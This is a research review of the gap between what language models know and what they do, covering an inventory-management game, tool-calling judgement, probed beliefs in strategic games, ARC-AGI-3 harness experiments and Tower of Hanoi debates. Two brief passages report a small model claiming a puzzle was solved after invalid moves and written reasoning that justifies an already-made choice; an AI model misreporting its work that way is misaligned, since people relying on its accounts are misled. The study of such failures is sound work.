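skill = (simple player's cost − model's cost) / (simple player's cost − reference player's cost)

In one game, the simple player spent $9,101, the reference player averaged $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Its skill score was therefore 562 / 2,169, or 0.26. A negative score means the model would have done better by ignoring the signs. A score above 1 is possible because the reference player makes the best bet it can and sometimes loses.

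Four models each played the same 50 games once. Another language model read the reasons they gave each week and listed the problems they mentioned, without being told which problems were real.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill score | Games cheaper than the simple player | Ran short in problem weeks it diagnosed | Ran short in problem weeks it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 26% | 14% |
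| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 26% | 11% |

The models named the problems about equally often, usually in the week they began, but their costs differed widely. The two models with negative scores named problems slightly sooner than the other two. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at acting on the problems they identify.

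Deb and Krishnan measure the knowing-doing gap by how often a model ran short of stock in weeks when it had correctly named a current problem. The rate was highest, between 34% and 43%, in games with long port congestion and rising demand. But a high rate is not clear evidence of inaction. All four models ran short more often in problem weeks they diagnosed than in ones they missed, probably because severe problems are easier to notice. A shortage may also result from an order the model failed to place weeks earlier. And a model can avoid running short by overspending, so the two models with the highest costs do not look bad on this measure. Deb and Krishnan note these problems and do not use the rate to rank the models.

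According to its written reasons in one game, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised in week 16 that the port was becoming congested and skipped its sea order. By week 22 it had no stock left, but it still ordered nothing, because it counted 104 units stuck behind the congestion as enough to cover demand. The reference player kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake in another game. It correctly identified a two-week canal closure, but then fixed its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 units, when demand was about 20 a week and another 117 were already on the way. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. In 87% of the games with a spike in freight prices, it never fixed its rate, although it mentioned the spikes in its reasons.

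### Naming a problem and knowing what to do about it

"Knowing" requires less in STOCKTAKE than in the slot-machine test. Gemma had worked out which arm to pull, whereas a model in STOCKTAKE gets credit for naming the port as a problem even if it hasn't worked out what to order in response. Claude Sonnet 5's decision followed from its written reasons, which contained a planning mistake and did not conclude that it should order more. A hint to act on its diagnosis might not have helped, since by its own reasoning it was already doing so.

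The detection rate also ignores false alarms. A model that named all six problems every week would detect each one immediately. If Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro often named problems that were not there, that could explain both their quick detection and their high costs, and they would be failing partly because they misread the signs. Deb and Krishnan offer some evidence against this for Claude Sonnet 5. In the nine games where it did worse than the simple player, about nine in ten of its air orders coincided with a real disruption. They do not give a similar figure for the two weakest models.

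STOCKTAKE shows that models can spot a problem and still handle it badly, but not how often they knew the right response and chose another. Also asking the models each week which order would be cheapest would help to distinguish a failure to plan from a failure to follow the plan.

### Saying which tools a task needs, then using them

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared models' judgement with their behaviour more directly in *From Knowing to Acting*. Models can often call outside tools, such as a weather service, but some tasks don't need any. The researchers gave 18 models 1,076 tasks, of which 310 needed tools throughout, 398 needed none and 368 were a mixture.

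Li and colleagues gave each model every task under two conditions. In one, the model could not carry out the task and only had to name the tools it would need. In the other, it did the task and was free to use tools or not. They then took the share of tasks where the model judged correctly but acted wrongly and subtracted the share where it judged wrongly but acted correctly. A positive result means that the model judged correctly more often than it acted correctly.

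On tasks that needed tools, this gap was 42.58 points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 points for the reasoning version. Results on other kinds of task were less encouraging.

| Tasks | Version of Qwen3-235B | Judged correctly, acted wrongly | Judged wrongly, acted correctly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need tools | Ordinary | 43.87% | 1.29% | 42.58 |
| Need tools | Reasoning | 4.31% | 2.35% | 1.96 |
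| Mixed | Ordinary | 3.80% | 8.15% | −4.35 |
| Mixed | Reasoning | 4.17% | 13.33% | −9.16 |
| Need no tools | Ordinary | 1.76% | 38.94% | −37.18 |
| Need no tools | Reasoning | 19.85% | 13.57% | 6.28 |

The reasoning version did improve on tasks that needed a tool. The ordinary version nearly always knew that it needed the tool but often did not call it, while the reasoning version usually called it. The percentages for the reasoning version fit a total of 255 tasks, not 310, so Li and colleagues may have left some out. Even if, on each of the other 55, it had known that it needed the tool and not called it, the gap between knowing and calling would be about 19 points, less than half that of the ordinary version.

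When no tool was needed, the share of cases in which the model recognised this but called one anyway rose from 1.76% to 19.85% in the reasoning version. The difference between the two versions is therefore simpler than the drop from 42.58 to 1.96 suggests. The reasoning version called tools more readily, which helped when a task needed them and hurt when it did not.

A model can also have a gap close to zero and still make many errors. On the mixed tasks, both versions had small gaps because they judged and acted wrongly in at least 80% of cases. Reasoning models can also have large gaps. DeepSeek-R1's gap was 44.51 points on tasks that needed tools. GPT-5's was 72.55 points on the mixed tasks, mainly because it judged much better than it acted.

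The judgement score also depends on how the question is worded. Asking a model to list the tools a task needs may imply that the task needs some. That might be why the ordinary Qwen3 model so often named tools for tasks that needed none and then did not use them. A model could also act wrongly and still complete the task. Another model, Qwen3-Max, completed 96% of the tasks that needed no tools, although it often called tools for them.

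### What a model's own beliefs are worth

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu measured the gap in points in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026). In their main game, two players each choose A or B at the same time, and the model's payoff depends on both choices. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model doesn't know but can estimate from earlier rounds.

Suppose A pays the model 8 points if the opponent also plays A and 1 point if the opponent plays B, while B pays 3 and 5 points respectively. If the model believes that the opponent plays A 70% of the time, it should expect:

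A: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9 points

B: 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6 points

A is the best response to this belief. If the belief is accurate and the model plays A only 60% of the time, it averages 0.6 × 5.9 + 0.4 × 3.6 = 4.98 points per round, which is 0.92 less than if it always played A.

Sobotka and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs both by asking it and by training a probe, a simple formula that predicts the opponent's strategy from the model's internal activity just before it chooses. The probed beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones.

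Sobotka and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B on 1,000 games each. A player who always gave the best response to the probed belief would have earned more than the model in about 95% of games. Any model that sometimes picks the worse option loses at least a little, so the size of the loss is more informative than this percentage. Llama got only 34.4% of the way from random choice to the best possible play, and acting on its probed beliefs would have closed 96.2% of the remaining distance. The result was similar when they counted only the option to which the model gave the highest probability of being right, and when they used stated beliefs instead of probed ones.

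Some of the loss came from a preference for the letter A. When A was the best response, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was best, it gave B a much lower probability. Swapping the labels showed that the model preferred the letter itself rather than whichever option came first. This preference is partly a problem with the answer format and has little to do with strategy.

The three models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning. Stating the probed belief in the prompt reduced their preference for A but did not consistently raise their payoffs, so giving them the relevant information was not enough to make them use it well.

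GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, did better. With two options, it would have gained from following its stated beliefs in only 8.5% of games, but this rose to 28.1% with three options. Comparing two options is simple, so the rise suggests that even small increases in difficulty can make the gap between stated beliefs and choices reappear.

### Does the measured belief guide the choice?

All these studies assume that the model could have acted on the belief they measure. But a probe might detect information that the model doesn't use when choosing, and the model might produce its stated belief only when asked. If so, its actions might be consistent with another belief that nobody measured.

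Sobotka and colleagues reply that their payoff comparison doesn't depend on how the model chooses. When the model made its choice, it had accurate information about the opponent in a form that later steps of its processing could easily read. The payoffs were in the prompt, so the model only had to compare two averages. If it relied on some other, less accurate belief, they argue, that would be one explanation of how it failed to use the accurate information, but it would still have failed. They add that the gap also appears with stated beliefs, which don't require a probe.

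The reply shows that the models left useful information unused, but it is less convincing as evidence that they knew what to do. The belief in the payoff comparison is essentially how often the opponent has played A, and a simple formula applied to the game's history estimated this almost as well as the probe did. The probe may therefore be computing part of the estimate itself from the model's record of past moves. When Sobotka and colleagues ran the same check on other beliefs, such as which type of opponent the model faced, the probe did much better than the formula, but they did not use those beliefs to calculate the lost payoffs. The results with stated beliefs are stronger evidence that the models knew what to do, because the models made those estimates themselves.

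They also tried to change the models' beliefs by pushing internal activity towards a different opponent strategy. This moved the models' choices in the expected direction in about 70% of trials of the A-or-B game, where chance would give 50%. The probed belief therefore seems to influence the choice, but not much.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20B move through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. For each of 3,194 moves, they used probes to estimate where the model believed it was. They inferred how much it valued each position from the moves it made, and calculated how much value it lost by not choosing the best move given those beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing.

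For positions the probe had not seen in training, it identified the model's exact location 34.8% of the time before the reasoning and only 13.1% afterwards, so the improvement did not come from a clearer idea of position. Part of the improvement may come from the method, which infers the values from the model's own moves. Those values predicted the moves correctly 45.2% of the time after reasoning and 29.2% before it, where guessing would give 25%. Moves that fit the inferred values better will appear to lose less value.

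Okcu and colleagues then tested what could change the model's choice. When they replaced its reasoning with reasoning from a different situation, it usually chose the move that fitted the replacement. They also tried adding one sentence in favour of the model's second choice. This always changed its preferred move when it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and did so 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases.

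Editing the model's internal activity was much less effective, even at a point where a probe could accurately predict how decided the model was. Pushing the activity towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, as often as a random push of the same size. Replacing all the activity at that point with activity from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases. Okcu and colleagues caution that the model may still use the information there, since they tested only a few kinds of edit.

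The text a model writes can thus strongly affect its choice, but it does not always show when the model made that choice. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and asked for a move. The preferred move usually stopped changing about halfway through. When the text contained a clear decision, the preference had nearly always settled before it, typically by more than 500 tokens. Some of the reasoning after the preference settles may justify a choice the model has already made, so a correct argument in the text does not prove that the argument led to the action.

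## Unfamiliar video games with advice, facts and cues

The goal was clear in the slot machine and import business tasks, but in the video games of ARC-AGI-3, a model has to find out by playing what its actions do and what counts as winning. It can fail because it overlooks an object, misunderstands what the object does, or understands what the object does but doesn't act accordingly.

### Games without instructions

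The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. In each game, the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of legal actions, but no rules, goal or list of objects, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that people can solve all the games.

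The score, described in *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), rewards players who finish levels in few actions. For each completed level, it divides a human baseline by the player's number of actions and squares the result, up to a maximum of 1.15. The first level of a game called LS20 has a baseline of 22 actions, so a player who takes 44 gets 0.25. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. A player who matches the baseline on the first four of LS20's seven levels and then gets stuck earns (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 28, or about 36%.

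The best verified score for a leading model on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51% at launch to 7.78% in July, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described one setting that kept the model's earlier reasoning and another that condensed long histories. Neither gave the model hints about the games. With both settings enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of the game CD82, where no leading model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first.

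ARC Prize has since tested models with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the foundation released on 4 December. They appear here with the September scores for GPT-6 Astra.

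| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The scores with the adapter show that these models can nearly always work out the rules of a new game if they keep their own reasoning. The Standard scores alone understate this ability. GPT-6 Astra's Standard score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, while its score with the adapter was at least 98.4% at every setting in that range. Longer reasoning seems to have made up for some of the lost memory.

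ARC Prize also runs a competition for systems that work offline. Entrants have nine hours and one graphics card for 110 hidden games. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Aioanei and colleagues entered a quantised version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model that is small compared with the leading ones. Quantising rounds each of a model's internal numbers to save memory. The team's best run scored 34.38, and its nine runs averaged 29.4.

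Each turn, their harness sends the model a list of the actions just played, a picture of the board and a picture of the cells that changed. The model replies with Python code, which can inspect the record of the game or play one or more actions. When the conversation reaches about 118,000 tokens, the harness deletes the older half but keeps the full record of the game. The prompt contains no rules for any particular game, but it does give general advice, such as to run a test when confidence is low and to re-check anything that new evidence contradicts.

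### Noticing, stating and using a rule

In LS20, the player has to reach a goal that opens only if a figure called the key matches the goal's figure in shape, colour and orientation. Tiles on the floor change the key when the player steps on them. A bar shows how many moves remain, and the player loses a life when they run out.

Aioanei and colleagues replayed seven human recordings and four plays by the model on the game's own code, which showed which tiles each player had touched. Six of the human recordings completed all seven levels. The model's plays ended on levels 4, 5, 5 and 6.

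| Level | What is new | Median actions, six human recordings | Median actions, model plays that finished the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tile that turns the key | 16 | 36.5 |
| 2 | Tiles that refill the bar, and moves that cost twice as much | 57 | 45 |
| 3 | A tile that changes the key's colour, and strips that throw the player to the next wall | 67 | 89 |
| 4 | A tile that changes the key's shape | 55 | 103 |
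| 5 | A tile that moves along a track | 58.5 | 152 (one play) |

The model was as quick as people on level 2, where it needed only the turning tile it already knew. It fell behind on levels that added a new way to change the key.

In all four plays of level 3, the model named the new colour tile at the start, once calling it a "color wheel". In three of them, it still walked to the goal with a key of the wrong colour and lost a life. In all seven human recordings, the player went to the colour tile before the turning tile. A hint pointing out the colour tile would have helped little, because the model had already identified it.

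The fourth model play shows a different fault. The model stated a rule precisely enough to calculate with, but it didn't resolve the evidence against it. Of the 17 measurements of the move bar that the model printed, eight suggested that a move uses four cells and three contradicted this. The model built the four-cell rule into its route-planning program, which predicted that a plan of 45 actions would leave eight cells, but the game ended at action 22. Aioanei and colleagues couldn't determine whether the rule was wrong, the model had misapplied it, or the model had misread the bar.

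In one play of another game, M0R0, the model showed a small knowing-doing gap. It had written a simulation in which two squares could not overlap, although the level requires them to. It noticed that this was an assumption and proposed pressing RIGHT to see what would happen, but its next actions began with DOWN.

Aioanei and colleagues suggest that people have more "momentum in inquiry", the tendency to keep investigating something puzzling even when they could already reach the goal. In 9 of 18 human recordings of LS20, the player turned the key a second time before entering the goal on level 1, and so saw again what the tile does. The model turned it again in one of four plays. But 11 of the human recordings, including seven of the nine with a second turn, come from an older version of the game with a different starting position. In the current version, people turned the key again in two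 of seven recordings, which is hardly different from the model's one in four.

### Summaries on every turn

Aioanei and colleagues first tried giving the model more information throughout the game. On every turn, a program added a summary of the effects of recent actions, repeated changes, blocked moves, similar figures and how the previous level had ended. The summary contained no goals or recommended moves.

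On the competition hardware, the model played ten games per run and completed 43, 42 and 41 levels in three runs with the summaries, and 45 in each of two runs without them. When the games and server were the same, it completed 41 levels with the summaries and 45 without. The harness had to cut the conversation 20 times with the summaries and 13 times without. Late in a game, the summaries took up 58% of each turn's message.

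Summaries had helped GPT-4 and Gemini Pro with slot machines, but there they replaced a long list of results and saved the model some arithmetic. In the video games, they were added to everything else, and the model lost more of its own earlier reasoning as a result. In shorter runs of 25 minutes, on six games and a different server, the summaries made almost no difference. That would make sense if lost history was the problem, since a short game fills less of the available space. But the differences are small in both settings, and the researchers mention slower processing and overlapping descriptions as other possible causes.

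### Advice to check and the missing fact

To find out what kind of help the model needed, Aioanei and colleagues chose eight levels on which one play had been far less efficient than another. On six of these levels, the model found a useful rule in the less efficient play but then misread or miscalculated evidence already in its own output.

The researchers went back to the moment of the error and asked the model for a new reply many times. Some requests were unchanged, some added five sentences advising the model to check its work, and others added a computed note that stated the missed fact. A reply counted as a match if its next step agreed with the step taken at that point in a successful play.

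| Game and what the model had missed | Unchanged | Advice to check | Note with the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR25: the controls switch to another object | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| R11L: a click places the piece | 15 of 32 | 3 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| FT09, level 2: a mistake in copying one cell | 2 of 32 | 0 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| FT09, level 1: a pattern that didn't really match | 7 of 48 | 1 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
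| TU93: a move from the successful play | 3 of 32 | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

With the advice, the share of matches was lower in four of the five cases and about the same in TU93. If the model's only fault had been that it didn't think to check, this hint should have helped. The note worked much better, although in most of the errors the researchers examined, the model already had the evidence it needed to derive the fact. The model could use the correct reading of the evidence but often couldn't find it, even when told to look. That is closer to a capability failure than an initiative failure. Aioanei and colleagues connect their result with work by Tyen and colleagues (2024), who found that language models could not find reasoning errors but could correct them when told where they were.

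The comparison may somewhat understate the value of the advice. The default prompt already included an instruction to test ideas, so the five sentences of advice added little. The scoring could also penalize a model for following the advice, because a move that usefully tests an idea counts as a mismatch if the successful play has a different move at that point.

Two computed descriptions of an action that ended a level were true but had no effect in 32 replies. When a person wrote a correction that directly addressed the model's mistaken claim, the model adopted it in 10 of 16 replies.

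Aioanei and colleagues then tested a package for whole games. It combined computed notes with test actions, error reports from the model's own programs and a reset that the model could request. The model played the 25 public games 39 times with the package and 39 times without it. Its average score was 19.19 with the package and 18.84 without. The difference of 0.35 has a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be due to chance. It came mostly from two games that the researchers had used to develop the package.

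A better next move didn't lead to a better game, possibly because a level takes dozens of moves and a corrected model can soon make another mistake. The successful notes also relied on the researchers already knowing where the play had gone wrong, an advantage that no automatic package has.

### Restarting a failed play

A test of single replies can't show whether a correction wins the level. Replaying the level with the correction doesn't settle it either, because a language model's replies vary and a second attempt might have succeeded anyway. Aioanei and colleagues therefore used a restart method:

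1. Choose a recorded play and the decision point where the fix might help.
2. Replay the recorded actions on the game's own code up to that point, so that the board is the same as it was then.
3. Restore the model's conversation from the same moment.
4. Let the model continue ten times with the fix and ten times without it.
5. Stop each continuation when the model completes the level or uses up a fixed number of tokens, which is the same for both groups. Running out counts as a failure.
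6. Compare how many continuations in each group completed the level.

The researchers wrote down the outcomes and decision rules before each round. Twenty continuations took 20 to 35 minutes on the competition hardware. The method needs a complete record of what the model received and a game that a program can replay exactly. Its results apply only to the chosen point in the game and the chosen token limit, so a fix that helps at the fourth click of one level may not help ten moves later.

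### A cue to a board the model had not seen

Aioanei and colleagues used this method to test a cue about missing pictures. In 2,832 of 4,434 recorded turns, the model played several actions at once, and the harness did not necessarily show it the boards in between. On level 4 of the game VC33, the model made seven clicks in one turn. The fourth click turned a bar orange and the fifth turned it grey again. The model could have found the orange bar in the record, but it didn't mention the colour until 32 actions later, and it lost the level.

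The cue appears when a colour has been on the board only between two pictures. It names the colour, its position and the action that produced it, and points to the right entry in the record. It doesn't explain what the colour means.

| Decision point | Completed without the cue | Completed with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| VC33 level 4, first play | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| VC33 level 4, another play | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
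| DC22 level 4 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| WA30 level 2 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| M0R0 level 3 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

At the first VC33 point, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in fifty. But the researchers designed the cue after finding this problem in VC33, so the cue was most likely to work in that game. At the three points in other games, the model mentioned the colour in 29 of 30 continuations with the cue and 9 of 30 without it, but it completed the level in 14 of 30 in both cases. The colour may not have mattered on those levels.

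A second cue, about an earlier animation in LS20, was meant to help the model understand the strips that throw the player across the board. The model completed level 3 in 16 of 20 continuations with the cue and 12 of 20 without it, but this gain is hard to attribute to the cue. The difference could be chance, and the model went to the colour tile before trying the goal in 8 of 20 continuations in each group, so the behaviour the researchers wanted to change stayed the same.

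The continuations without any cue may be the most useful result. At the four points in the second round, the original plays had failed after using 82,000 to 127,000 tokens on the level. When the model restarted from those points with no help and at most 60,000 tokens, it completed the level in 19 of 40 attempts.

The equal group without the cue shows that the cue rescued no additional games in DC22, WA30 and M0R0. Comparing the cue only with the recorded failures would have credited it with rescuing 14 of 30 lost games. With a single retry at each of the four points, an ineffective fix would have appeared to work at about two of them.

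The unaided recoveries also make it harder to separate capability from initiative. A model that wins half the time from the same position with the same prompt can do what the level requires, and sometimes does it without a hint. The recorded failure was only one of the ways its play could have gone. Where recovery is rare, a lack of ability is more plausible. On level 2 of the game LF52, the model succeeded in one of ten attempts without help and none of ten with the animation cue, though more time might have changed these results.

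### Training the model to check

Aioanei and colleagues also looked for a more general fault in plays that ended on a level the model failed to complete. They had stronger AI models read 109 of these plays alongside the games' code. The main cause these models identified most often was a wrong theory of the level, in 38 plays.

In one group of 50 plays, the model always stated a rule. The readers judged that it tested the rule properly before relying on it in 11 plays, tested it partly in 25 and didn't test it in 14. These counts depend heavily on the reader. Of the 32 plays that were read again, eight had proper tests according to the first reading and 21 according to the second.

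Some of the difficulty comes from checks that would pass even if the model were wrong. In CD82, a game where the player pours colours, the model took its success on level 3 as proof that its whole table of pours was correct. But its winning plan never used a left pour, so the win didn't test the table's entry for left pours.

The researchers then trained the model to check more. They asked it to rewrite earlier replies to include checks, such as comparing a rule's predictions with the record of the game. Of 832 rewrites, 736 contained the required pattern. In the original replies, the model had made such a comparison in 20 of the 504 cases where it used a program to predict the next board. The model could evidently write checks when asked but seldom did so unprompted, which fits the definition of an initiative failure.

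They trained the model on the rewrites but left out the request for checks, so it would learn to check without being asked. Both versions then played the same 30 new games once, with 48 minutes for each.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that defined a rule | 68 | 678 |
| Of those, replies that checked it against the record | 12 (18%) | 559 (82%) |
| Replies to a surprise that compared and tested expectations | 4 of 75 (5%) | 42 of 597 (7%) |
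| Median tokens per reply | 378 | 1,370 |
| Levels completed | 141 | 55 |
| Games won | 22 | 7 |

Training made the model check its rules far more often, but it completed fewer than half as many levels. The model resembles the children with a mediational deficiency, who used the memory aid but remembered no better, except that the model got worse. Every training example contained a check, so none showed when a check isn't worth the time. The model's replies also became more than three times as long, which is a disadvantage under a time limit.

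Something other than the checks may have caused the loss. Training changed other behaviour too, and may have damaged abilities that the researchers didn't measure. They also didn't establish that the individual checks were correct. The trained model barely improved at the harder skill of testing different explanations for a surprise. Letting both versions play without a time limit would show how much of the loss came from slower replies.

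### What carries over to stronger models

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next can do much better than it did in these experiments. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built on the same 176-billion-parameter model. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, more than twice the 34.38 that Aioanei and colleagues achieved. Both had one graphics card and nine hours.

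Frieder's agents write confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs into files that survive when the conversation grows too long. Aioanei and colleagues had found a need for such a record. In one of their plays, the model worked out that passing over a coloured square changes a shape's colour, but after the harness cut the conversation, the model described a later goal as "color-agnostic". Frieder also compressed and retrained the model, and one of the submissions selected for the competition used further reinforcement learning, so the results can't be attributed to the files alone.

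Checking may still help other models, even though training Qwen to do it had a disappointing result. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, in which a model writes a game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.33% in ARC Prize's own test. Part of that gain may come from second attempts, because Zeng and colleagues used a higher reasoning setting to rerun games that had scored below 80, and kept the better score. Even so, a stronger model evidently gained from a procedure built around the kind of check that Qwen learned to make. It may write more accurate programs, and Schema also gives it a way to use the results of the check.

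Qwen's exact figures are weak evidence about the leading models. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, so it doesn't share Qwen's general difficulty with these games. A stronger model might find its own mistakes when told to check, or ignore a note that Qwen would have followed.

The problem of unaided recovery does carry over, because it arises with any model whose replies vary, although the rate will differ. The harm from extra text probably carries over in some form too. The leading models lose far more than Qwen did when a harness discards their reasoning, with a gap of 30 to 48 points between the two ARC Prize harnesses. Aioanei and colleagues' summaries displaced only part of Qwen's history, and nobody appears to have tested similar summaries on a leading model that keeps its reasoning. These games may no longer suit that test, since a model that already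 scores 100% cannot improve.

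## Long puzzles with the method supplied or the answer format changed

The hard part of the ARC-AGI-3 games is discovering the rules. The Tower of Hanoi has few rules and a well-known solution, but the solution can take thousands of moves, and one wrong move ruins it. In 2025, researchers disagreed about why reasoning models failed on long versions of this puzzle. They tested their explanations by giving models the method, asking for a different kind of answer, and splitting the task into small pieces.

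### The puzzle and its solution

The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The standard solution is recursive, which means that it solves a large puzzle by solving smaller versions of the same puzzle. To move n disks:

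1. Move the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Move the n − 1 smaller disks on top of it.

If T(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then T(n) = 2 × T(n − 1) + 1. One disk takes 1 move, so two disks take 3, three take 7 and four take 15. In general, T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1, and no solution is shorter. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, but the method stays the same.

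### Collapse at about eight disks

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller version of R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which reasoned before answering. The models had to list every move in a single answer. A program checked the list, and one illegal move failed the whole attempt.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always succeeded with five disks, which take 31 moves. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles and almost none with nine. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but less once they neared collapse, even though most were well below their output limits.

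Shojaee and colleagues then added the recursive method to the prompt as pseudocode, a program outline in near-ordinary language. Accuracy did not improve and still collapsed at about the same point. They had expected following a method to take much less work than finding one, so they concluded that the models have trouble both devising a strategy and carrying out logical steps.

A full method is the most explicit hint possible, so it should have helped if the models had failed because they didn't know the method or didn't think of using it. But it could have made no difference because the models already knew the method. To check this, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with a less familiar puzzle, in which red and blue checkers have to swap sides, and again the pseudocode didn't help. However, the pseudocode for that puzzle only describes a search that tries moves and backs up when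 it gets stuck. The model still had to find the solution, so its failure is weak evidence that it couldn't follow prescribed steps.

### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the failures came mainly from the design of the experiment. One objection was that some answers were too long for the models' token limits. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, ten disks take 1,023 moves and 10,230 tokens, well within the limit of 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves and 327,670 tokens, about five times the limit. A list for 12 disks fits but leaves only about 23,000 tokens for reasoning. With 13 or more disks, no model with this limit could succeed in this format, however well it reasoned. A limit of 100,000 tokens would fit 13 disks but not 14.

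The token limit doesn't explain a collapse in accuracy at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models end their answers before reaching the limit. One model did so in an informal replication and wrote that it was avoiding a long answer.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also reported that the first wrong move usually comes around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. A model that only stopped early would leave the list incomplete but make no wrong moves, so early stopping is unlikely to be the main cause of the failures.

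*BeyondBench* (2025) shows a failure of this kind by Qwen3-4B, a small model, on a puzzle with seven disks. At move 23 the model put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued with invalid moves until move 63, when it stated that all the disks had reached the goal. Six disks can be solved in 63 moves, but seven need at least 127.

Lawsen's second objection is that Shojaee and colleagues included unsolvable versions of another puzzle and counted them as failures by the models. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, there is no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues now use at most five pairs, and point out that the models they tested mostly failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

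In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river crossings. Gemini had little trouble when the boat held two people, as in the three-pair puzzle, so not every reasoning model of the time shared that weakness. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take almost 200 crossings but follow an easy pattern in which two pairs repeatedly cross and one pair rows back. Five pairs with a boat for three were much harder, although the solution is far shorter, so the number of moves is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

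Lawsen also changed the answer format by asking for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

This could explain why the pseudocode made no difference, because a model that can write the program already has the method. Writing the program doesn't show that the model can carry out the method, since the computer running the program does that. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so producing one doesn't prove understanding. That may be true, but the models failed even when the prompt contained the method, so their main problem was carrying it out.

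### Small errors over many moves

A model's accuracy can fall sharply as puzzles get longer, even if it is equally reliable at every move. If each move has a 99.5% chance of being right, regardless of the others, the chance of a perfect solution is 0.995 raised to the power of the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 86% |
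| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.6% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that the models know the plan, because they follow it correctly for many moves. In their view, the models fail because they make mistakes in executing it. They tested execution alone with a simpler task. The model gets a list of words, each with a number, and on each turn it looks up one word and adds its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error.

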